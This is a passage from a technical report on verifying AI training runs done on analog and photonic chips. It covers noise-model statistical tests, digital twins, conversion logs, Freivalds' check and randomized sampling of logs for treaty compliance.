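Published experiments are far smaller than the runs a treaty would cover. For electronic devices, *All-in-One Analog AI Hardware* (2025) reports a simulation, based on measurements of an array of resistive memory cells, in which a three-layer network was trained to recognize handwritten digits. With a later algorithm related to Tiki-Taka, the network reached 96.9 percent accuracy, compared with 98.3 percent for digital training. Removing the average asymmetry of the devices raised the analog result to 97.6 percent. On a harder task, telling ten hand gestures apart, *Edge Training and Inference with Analog ReRAM Technology for Hand Gesture Recognition* (2025) reports 81 percent accuracy in a similar simulation, 4.5 percentage points below digital training.

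Training on a photonic chip is still less common than digital training, according to *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of physical neural computing. Ren and colleagues trained a 65-parameter network on one to perform a noisy version of exclusive-or, the task of telling whether two inputs are the same or different. The chip did the multiplications for the forward pass, the backward pass and the gradients. A controller summed the gradients over all 200 examples and updated the weights once per pass through the data. After 80 updates, the network classified 94 percent of the training examples correctly.

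This was a single run, so it doesn't show how much results vary between runs. The controller stored the weights as numbers and used lookup tables to convert them to voltages, so the experiment belongs with the digital-weight designs. Saving all 65 parameters after each of the 80 updates would take only 5,200 numbers, and a verifier could then check any update separately.

Other chips estimate gradients without a backward pass. In *Fully analog end-to-end online training*, Guo, Aadhi and colleagues (2025) trained a silicon chip with two microring weights. They randomly shifted both weights up or down by a small amount and estimated the gradient from the measured change in loss. Accuracy passed 90 percent on a task with a straight boundary between two classes and 80 percent on one with a curved boundary. After the second run had converged, its accuracy still fluctuated with a standard deviation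 of about 1 point. Repeated runs might differ by more than this variation within one run.

With this method, the prover must record the random shifts. Even with perfect measurements, a gradient estimated from one set of shifts to *n* weights has a typical error of √(*n* − 1) times the length of the true gradient. For two weights, the error is as large as the gradient. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (Ranjan, Thakral and Sehgal, 2026) used a similar method to fine-tune the 1,796 weights of a simulated photonic digit classifier. For that many weights, the error is 42 times as large as the gradient. A verifier that knows the shifts can repeat this error exactly, so only the measurement noise is left to explain.

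### How long a segment can be

Re-execution is informative as long as honest errors are clearly smaller than the distance the weights move. If the verifier sets its tolerance at three times the typical honest error, that error must stay below a third of the movement for the verifier to reject a segment that nobody computed. With digital weights, 10 percent random error, 2 percent bias and updates in random directions, this limits a segment to about 230 steps. Halving the bias through better calibration extends the limit to about 910 steps. Much longer segments work if the updates are mostly aligned. At the very start of training, the verifier should check only a few steps at a time.

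Training is much harder to verify when the weights are stored in analog devices. With 16 levels and no record of the pulse choices, two honest runs of a short segment end with weights that differ by about 1.4 times the distance either run moved from its starting point. An honest prover would then have a larger error than one that skipped the segment. The write errors would average out only over very long segments with aligned updates, and over that many updates a small bias could become large.

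Recording the seed for the pulses helps a great deal, because most of the movement in a short segment comes from the random choice of pulses. If the verifier replays those choices, 30 percent pulse noise leaves an error of 30 percent of the movement. Gradient errors add to this by changing some of the choices. An 11 percent gradient error changes about 9 percent of the pulses and brings the total error to about 42 percent. A tolerance of twice that would still narrowly reject a skipped segment.

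The verifier also has to read the analog weights at both ends of the segment. If each reading is off by 0.01 and a typical update *u* is 0.001, the two readings together add an error of about 14*u*, more than the 10*u* that 100 updates in random directions should move the weights. Averaging a hundred independent reads at each end would reduce this error to 1.4*u*. A verifier can't simply shorten the segments to avoid the build-up of bias, as it can with digital weights, because the reading error becomes larger relative to the distance the weights move.

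## Testing a claimed update against a calibrated noise model

A verifier using a tolerance checks whether the recorded weights are close enough to the recomputed ones. It can learn more by testing whether this particular chip could have produced the recorded weights from the given inputs. TAO's thresholds limit the size of errors, but a chip's errors also have a typical spread and pattern, which a false record may not match. To check both, the verifier needs a calibrated noise model, which is a digital simulation of the chip with error statistics fitted to measurements of that chip.

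### The residual and the two hypotheses

The verifier runs the model from the recorded starting weights with the recorded data. This gives the expected final weights, *μ*, and the spread of honest results around them. The residual is the difference between the recorded weights, *W*, and the expected ones:

*r* = *W* − *μ*

The residual contains only noise if the record is accurate, and the same noise plus a deviation *d* if the record is false. The deviation might come from undisclosed data or a skipped update. The verifier has to decide which hypothesis fits the residual better.

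In the earlier example with one weight, an exact step gives 1.2, and the analog chip recorded 1.196. Suppose the chip's forward product has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 percent. The final weight then has a standard deviation of 0.004, so the recorded weight is one standard deviation from the exact result, which is within ordinary noise. A claimed weight of 1.3 would be 25 standard deviations away.

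If the chip stores its weights in analog devices, the calculation of the expected weights must account for the devices' unequal responses to upward and downward pulses. Wu and colleagues (2024) consider it impractical for the chip to cancel this effect, because it would have to read each weight and scale the pulses at the same time. A simulation can easily include the effect, but only if the verifier knows each device's symmetric point. On the simple device described earlier, with *τ* = 1, if the true symmetric point is 0.02 away from the assumed one, every expected update is wrong by 2 percent of its size, always in the same direction.

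### Deviations in any direction

A chi-square test divides each residual by the standard deviation of its noise, *σ*ᵢ, and adds up the squares:

*T* = Σᵢ (*r*ᵢ/*σ*ᵢ)²

Suppose a model has a million weights with independent, normally distributed errors of known size. Each squared term averages 1 in an honest run, so *T* averages 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of √2,000,000, or about 1,414. If a false record shifts every weight by 5 percent of its error's standard deviation, each term grows by 0.05² = 0.0025 on average. This adds 2,500 to *T*, or about 1.8 standard deviations. If the verifier sets its threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the honest average, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it misses about 71 percent of such records.

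### A named alternative

The verifier can do far better if it knows which deviation to look for. A likelihood-ratio test compares how probable the residual is with the suspected deviation and without it. For independent normal noise, this comes down to a weighted sum:

*S* = Σᵢ (*d*ᵢ*r*ᵢ/*σ*ᵢ²) / √(Σᵢ *d*ᵢ²/*σ*ᵢ²)

In an honest run, *S* averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the shift is present, *S* averages the square root in its denominator, which here is √(1,000,000 × 0.0025) = 50. A shift that chi-square could barely detect therefore moves *S* 50 standard deviations from its honest average. *S* is more sensitive because it picks up noise from only one direction instead of a million. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate misses fewer false records of this kind.

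The verifier can easily work out some directions. A skipped update leaves a deviation exactly opposite to the expected update, and a higher learning rate leaves one parallel to it. If the verifier suspects that the prover also trained on a particular forbidden dataset, it can use the gradient on that dataset as the direction. It can test a million candidate directions, because a threshold of 5.6 standard deviations keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 1 percent. An imperfect guess also helps, although the score falls from 50 to 5 if the guessed direction has a correlation of 0.1 with the real one.

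If the verifier knows only that the deviation is some combination of 10,000 directions, it can apply a chi-square test to those directions alone. The 5 percent shift then scores 17.7. But if the verifier doesn't have the data and can't guess it, it may know nothing about the direction, and then it can use only the full chi-square test.

### When the noise estimate is slightly wrong

The chi-square test requires a very precise estimate of the noise. If the verifier underestimates the noise by 0.2 percent, each squared term in an honest run averages 1.004 instead of 1. Over a million weights, this error alone raises the result by 2.8 standard deviations, more than the false record did. With the threshold above, the verifier would reject about 70 percent of honest runs. Overestimating the noise by 0.2 percent hides the false record completely.

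| Record | Verifier's noise estimate | Chi-square score | Score in the known direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Correct | 0 | 0 |
| Every weight shifted by 5% of its noise | Correct | 1.8 | 50 |
| Honest | 0.2% too low | 2.8 | 0 |
| Every weight shifted by 5% of its noise | 0.2% too high | −1.1 | 49.9 |

All scores are averages, measured in standard deviations of an honest result. A larger model doesn't make the shift easier to distinguish from calibration error, because the effects of both grow with the square root of the number of weights. In general, shifting every weight by a small fraction *δ* of its noise has the same effect on *T* as underestimating the noise by *δ*²/2. A verifier that knows the noise to within 1 percent therefore can't use this test to detect shifts below about 14 percent of the noise.

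A verifier can collect enough calibration data. If it estimates one overall noise level from *N* independent errors and tests *n* weights, the uncertainty in that estimate moves the score by about √(*n*/*N*) standard deviations. A hundred trusted segments with a million weights each would bring this down to 0.1. But the noise must stay the same between calibration and training. Thermal noise grows with the square root of absolute temperature, so if it dominates, warming the chip by one kelvin raises the noise by about 0.17 percent and the score by 2.4 standard deviations.

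Such errors barely affect the likelihood-ratio test, but it is vulnerable to a wrong expected value in the direction being tested. For example, a chip whose gain is 2 percent higher than the model assumes makes every update 2 percent too long, and so does a prover that secretly raises the learning rate by 2 percent. The verifier can't tell from the final weights which happened.

The shape of the noise distribution also affects the test. On the earlier device with 16 levels, an update of 0.001 leaves most weights unchanged and moves a few by 125 times the intended amount. If the verifier has no recorded seed to replay the pulse choices, the standard deviation of *T* is about eight times what it would be if the noise were normally distributed.

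### Correlated errors

Analog errors are often correlated, for example when one laser feeds many branches of a chip. If every pair of residuals has a correlation of 0.01, *T* still averages 1,000,000 in an honest run, but its standard deviation rises from 1,414 to about 14,200. A verifier that ignores the correlation and keeps a threshold meant to reject 1 percent of honest runs will reject about a quarter of them.

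The remedy is to use the full covariance matrix, *C*, which lists the variance of every residual and how strongly each pair varies together:

*T* = *r*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*r*

This discounts directions in which the chip is noisy, which also makes the verifier less able to detect deviations in those directions. If a false record raises every weight by 5 percent of that weight's noise, it looks like the shared error, and the likelihood-ratio score falls from 50 to 0.5. If the record raises half of the weights and lowers the other half, the shared error cancels and the score stays at 50.

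A million weights form about 500 billion pairs, too many to measure one by one. The verifier can instead model each weight's own noise plus a small number of shared causes, such as the laser or the temperature. With 20 shared causes, the model takes 21 million numbers.

Assuming a million independent errors is reasonable for analog weights, because each device makes its own write error, but not for digital weights, where the noise enters through the gradients. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each entry in the gradient for one example is the product of one of 1,000 forward values and one of 1,000 backward values. If digital circuits do this multiplication, errors in those 2,000 values determine the errors in all million weights, so the test has about 2,000 independent directions.

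This structure also allows a check that needs no noise estimate. With plain gradient descent and a batch of 256, the layer's update is a sum of 256 such sets of products. If the recorded update can't be written as such a sum, apart from rounding, noise in the analog core can't explain the discrepancy. A prover that trained on undeclared data with the same batch size would still pass.

### Testing many segments

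If the verifier tests 300 segments and wants a false-alarm rate of 1 percent for the whole run, it has to raise the threshold for each segment from 2.33 to about 4 standard deviations. It would then catch a segment with the 5 percent shift only 1.3 percent of the time.

Adding the chi-square scores of all segments works better. If every segment has the shift, the combined score is 1.8 × √300, or about 31 standard deviations. If one segment in ten has it, the combined score is 3.1. But calibration errors add up in the same way, and underestimating the noise by 0.2 percent gives an honest run a combined score of 49. The verifier can reduce this problem by comparing segments with each other, since a constant calibration error affects all of them equally. This works only if some segments were computed honestly and the noise is stable.

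For a named alternative, the verifier can also test segments one at a time and stop when the evidence is strong enough. In a sequential probability ratio test, it multiplies the likelihood ratios of successive segments until the product rises above 99 or falls below 1/99. This keeps false alarms and misses at about 1 percent each. If a false segment scores 0.5 on average, as in the laser example, and the shared error is independent between segments, the verifier needs about 36 segments on average, while a test with a fixed number of segments would need 87.

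A verifier can investigate a high score before making an accusation. For ambiguous findings in general, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation and then sample more heavily from the suspicious facility or activity. More intrusive inspection and a temporary shutdown are later options. On analog hardware, the second step could include recalibrating the chip that produced the suspicious segment.

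### Simulating electronic chips

*A flexible and fast PyTorch toolkit for simulating training and inference* (2021) introduced IBM's Analog Hardware Acceleration Kit, an open-source simulator for crossbar chips. The kit works inside PyTorch and replaces selected neural network layers with simulated "analog tiles". Users can set the noise in the weights and outputs, the devices' response to pulses, and how much devices vary from one to another and from pulse to pulse. They can also make the backward pass and updates ideal, to simulate a model that trains digitally and runs on an analog chip.

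Each tile contains a crossbar and its surrounding circuits, such as the converters. According to *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit for Neural Network Training* (2023), each tile can have its own settings, but users commonly give all the tiles on a chip the same ones. Shared settings are convenient for a designer predicting typical accuracy, but a verifier testing one chip's record would need settings fitted to that chip.

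The kit's noise figures come from measurements. *Guidance and Control Neural Network Acceleration using Memristors* (2025) reports that its model of phase-change memory is based on an array of a million devices and has read noise averaging about 2 percent of the programmed conductance, compared with about 1 percent for resistive memory cells. These averages are good enough for estimating accuracy but not for a chi-square test. If read noise dominates and a chip's real noise is 2.1 percent instead of 2.0, the chi-square statistic for an honest run with a million weights will be about 72 standard deviations above its expected value.

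### Photonic digital twins

Engineers often call a model fitted to one particular photonic chip a digital twin. In *Unveiling gauge-invariant on-chip phases from light intensity*, Li, Cataldo and colleagues (2026) fitted one to a silicon mesh with 12 inputs, 12 outputs and 66 interferometers. They set the heaters at random 4,000 times, each time sending light into one input and recording the power at every output. They then adjusted 750 model parameters to match 2,880 of these measurements. The parameters included the gain and offset of each heater and the imbalance of each coupler.

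On 400 held-out settings, the twin's predictions had a fidelity of 0.9987, where 1 means that the predicted and measured shares of light agree at every output. The team also tested the phases, which it had not used in the fit. Two settings can give identical powers for light in a single input but different phases, so they behave differently when light enters several inputs at once. The twin's average phase error ranged from 0.029 radians for 3 × 3 blocks of the mesh to 0.088 radians (5 degrees) for 10 × 10 blocks. This gives a verifier evidence that the twin also predicts quantities outside its calibration data.

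But the twin's errors were much larger than the chip's noise. Li, Cataldo and colleagues measured 20 settings ten times each. The average mismatch between readings of the same setting was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, and the average mismatch between the readings and the twin was 81 times larger. For small errors, this mismatch grows with the square of the error, so the twin's typical error was about nine times the noise. A chi-square test that allowed only for noise would reject honest results from this chip after a few outputs.

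The cause of the remaining error is unclear. Heat from other heaters explains little of it, since switching unused heaters changed the outputs by at most about 4 percent of the mismatch. The verifier could add the model's error to the covariance, but the error repeats whenever the settings repeat, so it doesn't average out like noise. It would be better to measure the chip at the settings used in the disputed segment. The ratio might be smaller on a working accelerator, because the team read the outputs one at a time with a power meter, and an accelerator's faster reads would be noisier.

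Other comparisons are weaker evidence that a model is accurate enough for this purpose. *Single chip photonic deep neural network with accelerated training* (2022) describes a digital twin fitted to 300 random matrices with 100 inputs each. The twin's test accuracy on a vowel-recognition task was 92.7 percent, comparable to the real chip's, but two networks can have equal accuracy and quite different outputs. Ranjan and colleagues' digital twin provides no evidence of accuracy on real hardware, because the chip it represents was itself simulated, with an assumed phase noise of 0.04 radians.

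### Bounds instead of probabilities

A verifier can also calculate every output a chip could produce if its manufacturing errors stay within certain limits. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) did this for a simulated analog circuit with 64 possible weight values. Its transistors have more than 50 parameters that vary in manufacturing, but two account for most of the variation in the output. They described each weight as a polynomial in these two parameters and added a small allowance for the rest.

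The method calculates the range of possible outputs layer by layer from the range of possible parameter values, and it tracks which errors have the same cause. Suppose two weights are 0.6*φ* and −0.4*φ*, where *φ* lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and both inputs are 1. The weighted sum is 0.2*φ*, which lies between 0.18 and 0.22. Treating the two errors as unrelated would give a range from 0.10 to 0.30. The method represents these linked ranges with shapes called polynomial zonotopes.

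With limits of three standard deviations on the main parameters, the calculated ranges contained 97.8 to 99.5 percent of the outputs from ordinary circuit simulations, depending on the network. For one input to a small image classifier, the calculation took 3.4 seconds, compared with more than 23 hours for 1,000 circuit simulations. Fitting the polynomials took 12 minutes and is needed only once per circuit design.

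However, the ranges quickly become too wide to be useful. Without manufacturing errors, the same classifier was right on 93 percent of test images. The team could guarantee the right answer for 81 percent with limits of one standard deviation, but for only 28 percent with limits of three. If the guaranteed range includes several answers, a false output can lie inside it.

Unlike a statistical test, this method doesn't require the probability of each error, so it suits a chip that the verifier hasn't measured. But it can't combine weak evidence from many weights. If every weight shifts by 5 percent of the standard deviation of its noise, nearly all of them stay within three standard deviations, and the check misses the change even when a likelihood-ratio test would give a score of 50.

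Bounds also suit fixed errors better than fresh noise. Normally distributed noise has no strict limit, and in an honest run with a million weights, about 2,700 would have errors beyond three standard deviations. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues leave noise and differences between neighboring devices to future work. A verifier could bound a chip's fixed parameters and test the remaining noise statistically. It could also require one set of parameter values to explain every segment from the same chip, since manufacturing errors don't change between segments.

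### Who measures the chip, and how often

The prover owns the chips and gains from making them look noisier than they are. If the verifier overestimates the noise by 10 percent, the prover can shift every weight by 46 percent of the real noise and still get an average chi-square score of zero. Baker and colleagues warn that a chip designer allied with the prover might misstate a chip's performance. They suggest comparing new chips with known ones, or taking chips apart layer by layer and scanning them. A scan can show a circuit's layout, but the verifier still has to measure its noise.

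The verifier could measure the noise of randomly chosen chips in its own laboratory. These measurements describe the design, but they may not describe the other chips in the data center at their working temperature. Alternatively, the verifier could insert test multiplications into the training run at random times, with inputs and weights it chooses. The prover shouldn't be able to tell these tests from ordinary work, or it could make the chip noisier only during them. The measurements would also have to stay confidential, because a model that predicts a chip well could help someone imitate it.

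How long a calibration lasts depends on the hardware. According to *Local Variance-Based Calibration of Programmable Photonic Interferometer Meshes* (2026), drift and changing phase noise make it hard to keep conditions stable in large circuits tuned by heat. Li, Cataldo and colleagues kept their chip at 25 °C and measured one reference setting 76 times during their experiments with several lit inputs, finding an average fidelity to the twin of 0.9982. A verifier could repeat reference measurements like these to detect when a model has gone out of date.

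The drift formula gives a rough recalibration schedule for phase-change memory. Suppose the verifier tests a million stored weights with 2 percent read noise, and each device's drift coefficient differs from its modeled value by 0.002. The resulting chi-square error stays below one standard deviation only while the weights are within about 0.075 percent of their predicted values. A calibration made one hour after the weights are written lasts about 27 minutes, and one made a day after lasts about 11 hours. During training, the chip keeps rewriting its weights, so the verifier would have to model drift from each new write.

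Calibration also takes measurement time. *Universal Broadband Linear Optical Transformations by an Interlaced Structured Integrated Photonic Processor* (2026) estimates that a different procedure could calibrate its chip five times faster, because heat doesn't spread between the chip's five layers of phase shifters. Chips with more thermal crosstalk would benefit less.

### The cost of simulation

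The cost of simulating a chip depends on the level of detail. Baker and colleagues report one expert's estimate that emulating a digital AI chip costs on the order of 10,000 times as much as running it, which would be practical only at very small scales. At that overhead, emulating 29 of a run's 100,000 equal segments, as in the earlier sampling example, would cost 2.9 times as much as the whole run. Emulating 29 of a million shorter segments would cost 0.29 times as much as the run. Simulating analog circuits transistor by transistor is also slow. Each circuit simulation of the small image classifier took about 84 seconds.

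A noise model can leave out most of this detail. If every weight in a column has fresh read noise of size *σ*_w, the sum of their effects on the output is a single random error with the variance

*σ*_w² Σⱼ *x*ⱼ²

The simulator therefore needs one random number per output instead of one per weight. For a column of 1,000 weights, drawing that number adds little computation to the multiplication. Errors that stay in the devices take more work to simulate, because the simulator has to store each device's state and response and update them at every pulse. The verifier can calculate the spread of errors directly for a single step with digital weights, but it may need to simulate a segment a hundred times or more to estimate how errors spread over several steps.

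## Recording converter outputs so that a run can be replayed digitally

The prover can keep a conversion log, which records the numbers that leave the chip's analog-to-digital converters. Everything that happens to those numbers afterwards is digital arithmetic, which the verifier can repeat exactly. Without the log, the verifier sees only the weights at the start and end of a segment, so it needs a noise model to predict how the chip's errors spread through the whole segment.

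Programmers use the same idea to catch intermittent bugs. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017) describes rr, a debugging tool that records every input crossing a boundary around a program and every random event inside it, then re-executes the rest. This works because processors are mostly deterministic. The logs still grow quite large, according to *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019). On an analog training machine, the boundary would be at the converters.

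Some analog training already produces most of this record. The BrainScaleS-2 chip computes with analog neurons that send each other short pulses called spikes. In *Demonstrating Analog Inference on the BrainScaleS-2 Mobile System* (2021), the chip runs the forward pass, and a host computer runs the backward pass and updates the weights. *jaxsnn* (2024) describes software that computes the updates from a list of spikes the chip returns. In *Scalable Network Emulation on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024), the chip also returns the neurons' voltages. Training on the chip's real outputs lets the network adapt to the chip's flaws. In *Pattern representation and recognition with accelerated analog neuromorphic systems* (2017), moving a network from software to analog hardware cut its accuracy from 97 to 72 percent, and 40 rounds of training with the hardware in the loop raised it to 95 percent.

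These researchers collected the outputs for training, and nobody appears to have published a system that uses converter outputs to verify a training run. The closest digital counterpart is the scheme by Jin and colleagues, which records the values that pass between groups of layers. It can leave out the values inside a group because they can be computed from the recorded ones. That isn't possible on an analog machine, so the log has to contain the result of every analog product.

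### Replaying one layer

The method works best when the master copy of the weights is in digital memory. In that case, the converters digitize every analog product of the forward and backward passes, and digital circuits apply the activation function (the nonlinear function between layers), compute the gradients and update the weights. To replay a complete run, the verifier needs only the converter outputs and the training data, because each layer's outputs determine the next layer's inputs.

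The earlier layer, with weight rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), turns the input (0.5, 1) into 1.1 and −0.2. An 8-bit converter with steps of 1/64 should output 70 and −13. Suppose noise changes the 70 to 71.

1. The verifier multiplies exactly and gets 70.4 and −12.8 steps. The logged values are 0.6 and 0.2 steps away. If the chip's noise has a standard deviation of 1.28 steps, as in the earlier example, both values are plausible.
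2. The verifier continues with the logged values. An activation function that sets negative numbers to zero gives 71/64 and 0.
3. The right answers are 1 and 0, so the errors are 7/64 and 0.
4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first row of weights becomes (0.59453125, 0.7890625), and the second stays the same.

The prover's digital circuits did the same arithmetic on the same numbers as the verifier, so the two sets of weights match bit for bit and the verifier can compare hashes. Without the log, the verifier would have continued from 1.1 and ended at (0.595, 0.79).

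Replaying from a log keeps noise from building up across layers. In the earlier 16-layer network, errors of 2 percent per layer grew to 8 percent at the output. With a log, the verifier checks each layer's 2 percent error separately, and a segment can be as long as storage allows. The verifier can also use the log to distinguish a chip whose gain is 2 percent too high from a prover that secretly raised the learning rate by 2 percent, which it can't do from the final weights alone. The gain error appears in the logged products, while the higher learning rate leaves the products consistent with the weights but makes the recorded update differ from the exact replay.

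The product check still has to allow for write noise, since the weights in the core never exactly match those in digital memory. Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022), in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*, estimated the actual weights on an IBM chip. They sent 2,048 random inputs through each of its 256 × 256 tiles and found the weights that best fit the outputs. This let them separate the error caused by wrong weights from the rest of the total error.

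A verifier could likewise estimate the weights from logged products, then test whether they are close enough to the claimed ones and whether the remainder looks like read noise. The estimate requires at least 256 different inputs between two writes, one for each weight that contributes to an output. With 2,048 inputs, the fit absorbs an eighth of the noise variance, which the test has to allow for.

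### Freivalds' check

Recomputing every logged product would take as many multiplications as the original run, but the verifier can use Freivalds' check instead. To test the prover's claim that the matrices *A* and *B* multiply to *C*, the verifier picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones, computes *Br* and then *A*(*Br*), and compares the result with *Cr*. For 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, this takes about 1,365 times fewer multiplications than computing *AB*.

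*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) shows by example why *r* should be random. *A* has the rows (2, 3) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (1, −6) and (1, 6). The correct product has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 6). A faulty computer swaps the columns and returns *C*′, with the rows (6, 5) and (6, 7).

| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *C*′*r* | Verdict |
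|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (6, 6) | Fails |
| (0, 1) | (6, 6) | (5, 7) | Fails |
| (1, 1) | (11, 13) | (11, 13) | Passes |

Freivalds proved that an incorrect matrix product passes a check with one random vector at most half the time, so checking with 20 independent vectors reduces the chance that it passes to below one in a million.

The vector (1, 1) gives an ordinary checksum, which adds up each row. Chip designers use checksums to find accidental faults. *Error Detection and Correction Codes for Safe In-Memory Computations* (2024) adds columns to a crossbar that hold the row sums of its weights, and compares their output with the digital total of the other columns' outputs. *A New Class of Geometric Analog Error Correction Codes* (2026) describes codes for crossbars that tolerate small errors and flag rare large ones, such as those from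 a shorted cell. But a prover that knows the checksum can falsify outputs without changing it, so the verifier should pick *r* only after the prover has committed to the log. Randomness also reduces the computation needed for the check. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (2026) finds that, for a method that must be right on every input, the computation needed to check a product grows with matrix size at the same rate as the computation needed to multiply.

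Ji and colleagues draw the entries of *r* from a normal distribution instead. In exact arithmetic, a false product then passes with probability zero. If the verifier accepts differences up to *ε*, the probability is at most

2Φ(*ε*/*σ̃*) − 1

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The verifier would calculate *σ̃* by taking the square root of the summed squared errors in each row of *C* and using the largest result. If *ε* is a hundredth of *σ̃*, a false product passes at most 0.8 percent of the time.

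Analog noise requires a much larger *ε*. Suppose the columns of *B* are a batch of 256 inputs, and every entry of *C* has independent noise of size *σ*. Multiplying by *r* combines the 256 errors in each row, so each number being compared has noise of about 16*σ*. A single output that is wrong by 10*σ* would stand out if the verifier recomputed it, but here it adds only about 10*σ*, which is too small to distinguish from the noise. Repeating the check with new vectors makes such errors easier to detect, but only slowly, and after about 256 repetitions the verifier has done more work than a full multiplication.

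Freivalds' check can still detect large falsifications. Suppose the noise is 2 percent of a typical output, and the prover invented the outputs for one of the 256 inputs. The noise in the comparison is then 32 percent of a typical output, while the invented values contribute about 140 percent. This discrepancy appears in every row, so the verifier will almost certainly detect it.

Recomputing a random sample of single outputs works better than Freivalds' check for small deviations spread over all outputs. On a 256 × 256 tile, recomputing one output takes 256 multiplications. With a batch of 256, Freivalds' check takes 768 multiplications for each number it compares, and that number is no more informative about such deviations than a single recomputed output.

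### The size of the log

One matrix-vector product on a 256 × 256 tile takes 65,536 multiply-accumulates (a multiplication followed by an addition) and gives 256 outputs. With 8-bit converters, each output takes one byte in the log, which is one byte for every 256 multiply-accumulates. A run of 10²⁵ operations, counting multiplications and additions separately, contains 5 × 10²⁴ multiply-accumulates. If they all run on such tiles, the log takes about 20 zettabytes, or 20 billion terabytes.

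The size of the recording depends on which values the prover saves. On the chip by Le Gallo and colleagues, each converter produces two 12-bit numbers, one for positive and one for negative current. A digital unit then corrects them for gain and offset, can set negative results to zero, and rounds to 8 bits. Saving the raw numbers takes 24 bits, three times as much as saving the rounded result, but the rounded result doesn't show the noise wherever the unit returned zero.

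| What the prover records | Log for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|
| Raw outputs, three bytes each | 59 zettabytes |
| One byte per output | 20 zettabytes |
| One byte per output, with weight gradients computed digitally | 13 zettabytes |
| One byte per sum of 16 tiles | 1.2 zettabytes |

The last row applies to layers with 4,096 inputs, where the chip has to add the results of 16 tiles anyway. Each recorded number then contains the noise of all 16, so the verifier can't tell which tile caused an error.

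Even digital logs of this kind are large. Using their most efficient settings, Jin and colleagues stored 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 samples used to train a 14-billion-weight model. Training took 11 percent longer, and hashing typically caused most of the added time.

Smaller tiles could make a log unnecessary. *Harnessing Intrinsic Noise in Memristor Hopfield Neural Networks for Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) simulated crossbars whose correct outputs are whole numbers. Rounding to the nearest whole number gave the exact result in 32 × 32 arrays, but the errors were too large for this in 128 × 128 arrays. A chip with the smaller arrays would need eight times as many conversions per multiplication as one with 256 × 256 tiles. An exact replay would also diverge at the first output rounded to the wrong number, which would happen about once in 1.7 million outputs with noise of a tenth of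 a step.

### Keeping a random sample

A random millionth of the 20-zettabyte log would take about 20 petabytes, which a large data center can store. As with segments, the prover must not be able to predict the sample. One way to ensure this is to divide the log into short windows and choose among them just after each one ends:

1. Each chip writes its converter outputs to a buffer, along with the digital inputs to each operation and a hash of the weights in use.
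2. When the window ends, the prover hashes the buffers, combines the hashes of all chips into one, and sends that hash to the verifier.
3. A random value that nobody could have known before then selects the chips whose data the prover must keep.
4. The prover overwrites the other buffers.

The buffer must hold one window plus whatever the chip produces while waiting for the random value. The chip by Le Gallo and colleagues performs up to 63.1 trillion operations per second, which gives about 123 gigabytes of one-byte outputs per second. The table assumes 10-millisecond windows. Storing the inputs too could double the figures.

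| Source of the random value | Assumed delay | Buffer per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Device in the same building | 1 millisecond | 1.4 gigabytes |
| Verifier on another continent | 100 milliseconds | 14 gigabytes |
| Public source with a new value every 30 seconds | Up to 30 seconds | 3.7 terabytes |

A device in the same building needs the least memory, but each side may suspect the other of controlling it. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) use a digital coin flip to solve this problem for a network gateway. The prover and the verifier each install a device. Each device commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers, which are combined into a random value. The gateway's devices prepare these values in bulk beforehand. For a conversion log, the devices could commit to their numbers beforehand but would have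 to wait for each window's hash before revealing them.

About 20,000 of these chips at full speed could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. The hashes for all the windows would take only 25 gigabytes. Keeping a millionth of the outputs means storing about 16 million windows of 1.2 gigabytes each, far more than the verifier needs to catch widespread cheating. If one window in a thousand is false and every false window fails its check, checking 3,000 windows (3.7 terabytes) gives a 95 percent chance of finding a false one. If only one of the 20,000 chips did false work, the same chance requires about 60,000 windows (74 terabytes).

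A prover could claim that a buffer failed whenever the draw selects a false window. In Cankaya's design, the prover fails a challenge outright if the data is missing or doesn't match its hash. Buffers will sometimes really fail, so the two sides would have to agree on an acceptable failure rate.

Sampling also prevents exact replay of the whole run, because the noise in the discarded windows is lost. The verifier can check the products in the windows it kept, but it cannot recompute a weight update from them alone, because the update adds up gradients from the entire batch. If the run has a million steps, each step lasts about 7.8 seconds, or 780 windows. The prover could store each window's contribution to the gradients until the step ends, which takes about 13 gigabytes per chip if each of its 64 tiles keeps the same weights throughout the step. A second draw would then select some tiles,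 and the verifier would add up their contributions, including any from other chips with copies of the same weights, and repeat the update exactly.

### Values that never reach a converter

If a machine updates its weights inside the analog devices, the updates don't pass through the output converters, so a recording of the converter outputs misses them. *Mixed-precision deep learning based on computational memory* (Nandakumar, Le Gallo and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier designs that send overlapping pulses along the rows and columns of a crossbar, which can change all its devices at once. The prover can record the pulses but not the devices' random responses to them, and reading the weights back adds noise.

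Nandakumar and colleagues' own design is easier to replay. A digital unit adds up the small changes to each weight and sends a pulse only when the total reaches the average effect of one pulse. *Mixed-precision training of deep neural networks using computational memory* (2017), an earlier account of the design, explains that analog-to-digital converters digitize the results of the forward and backward passes. A verifier could use those results to replay the totals and pulse counts exactly. The device values would remain uncertain, but the verifier could estimate them from later products, as Le Gallo and colleagues did.

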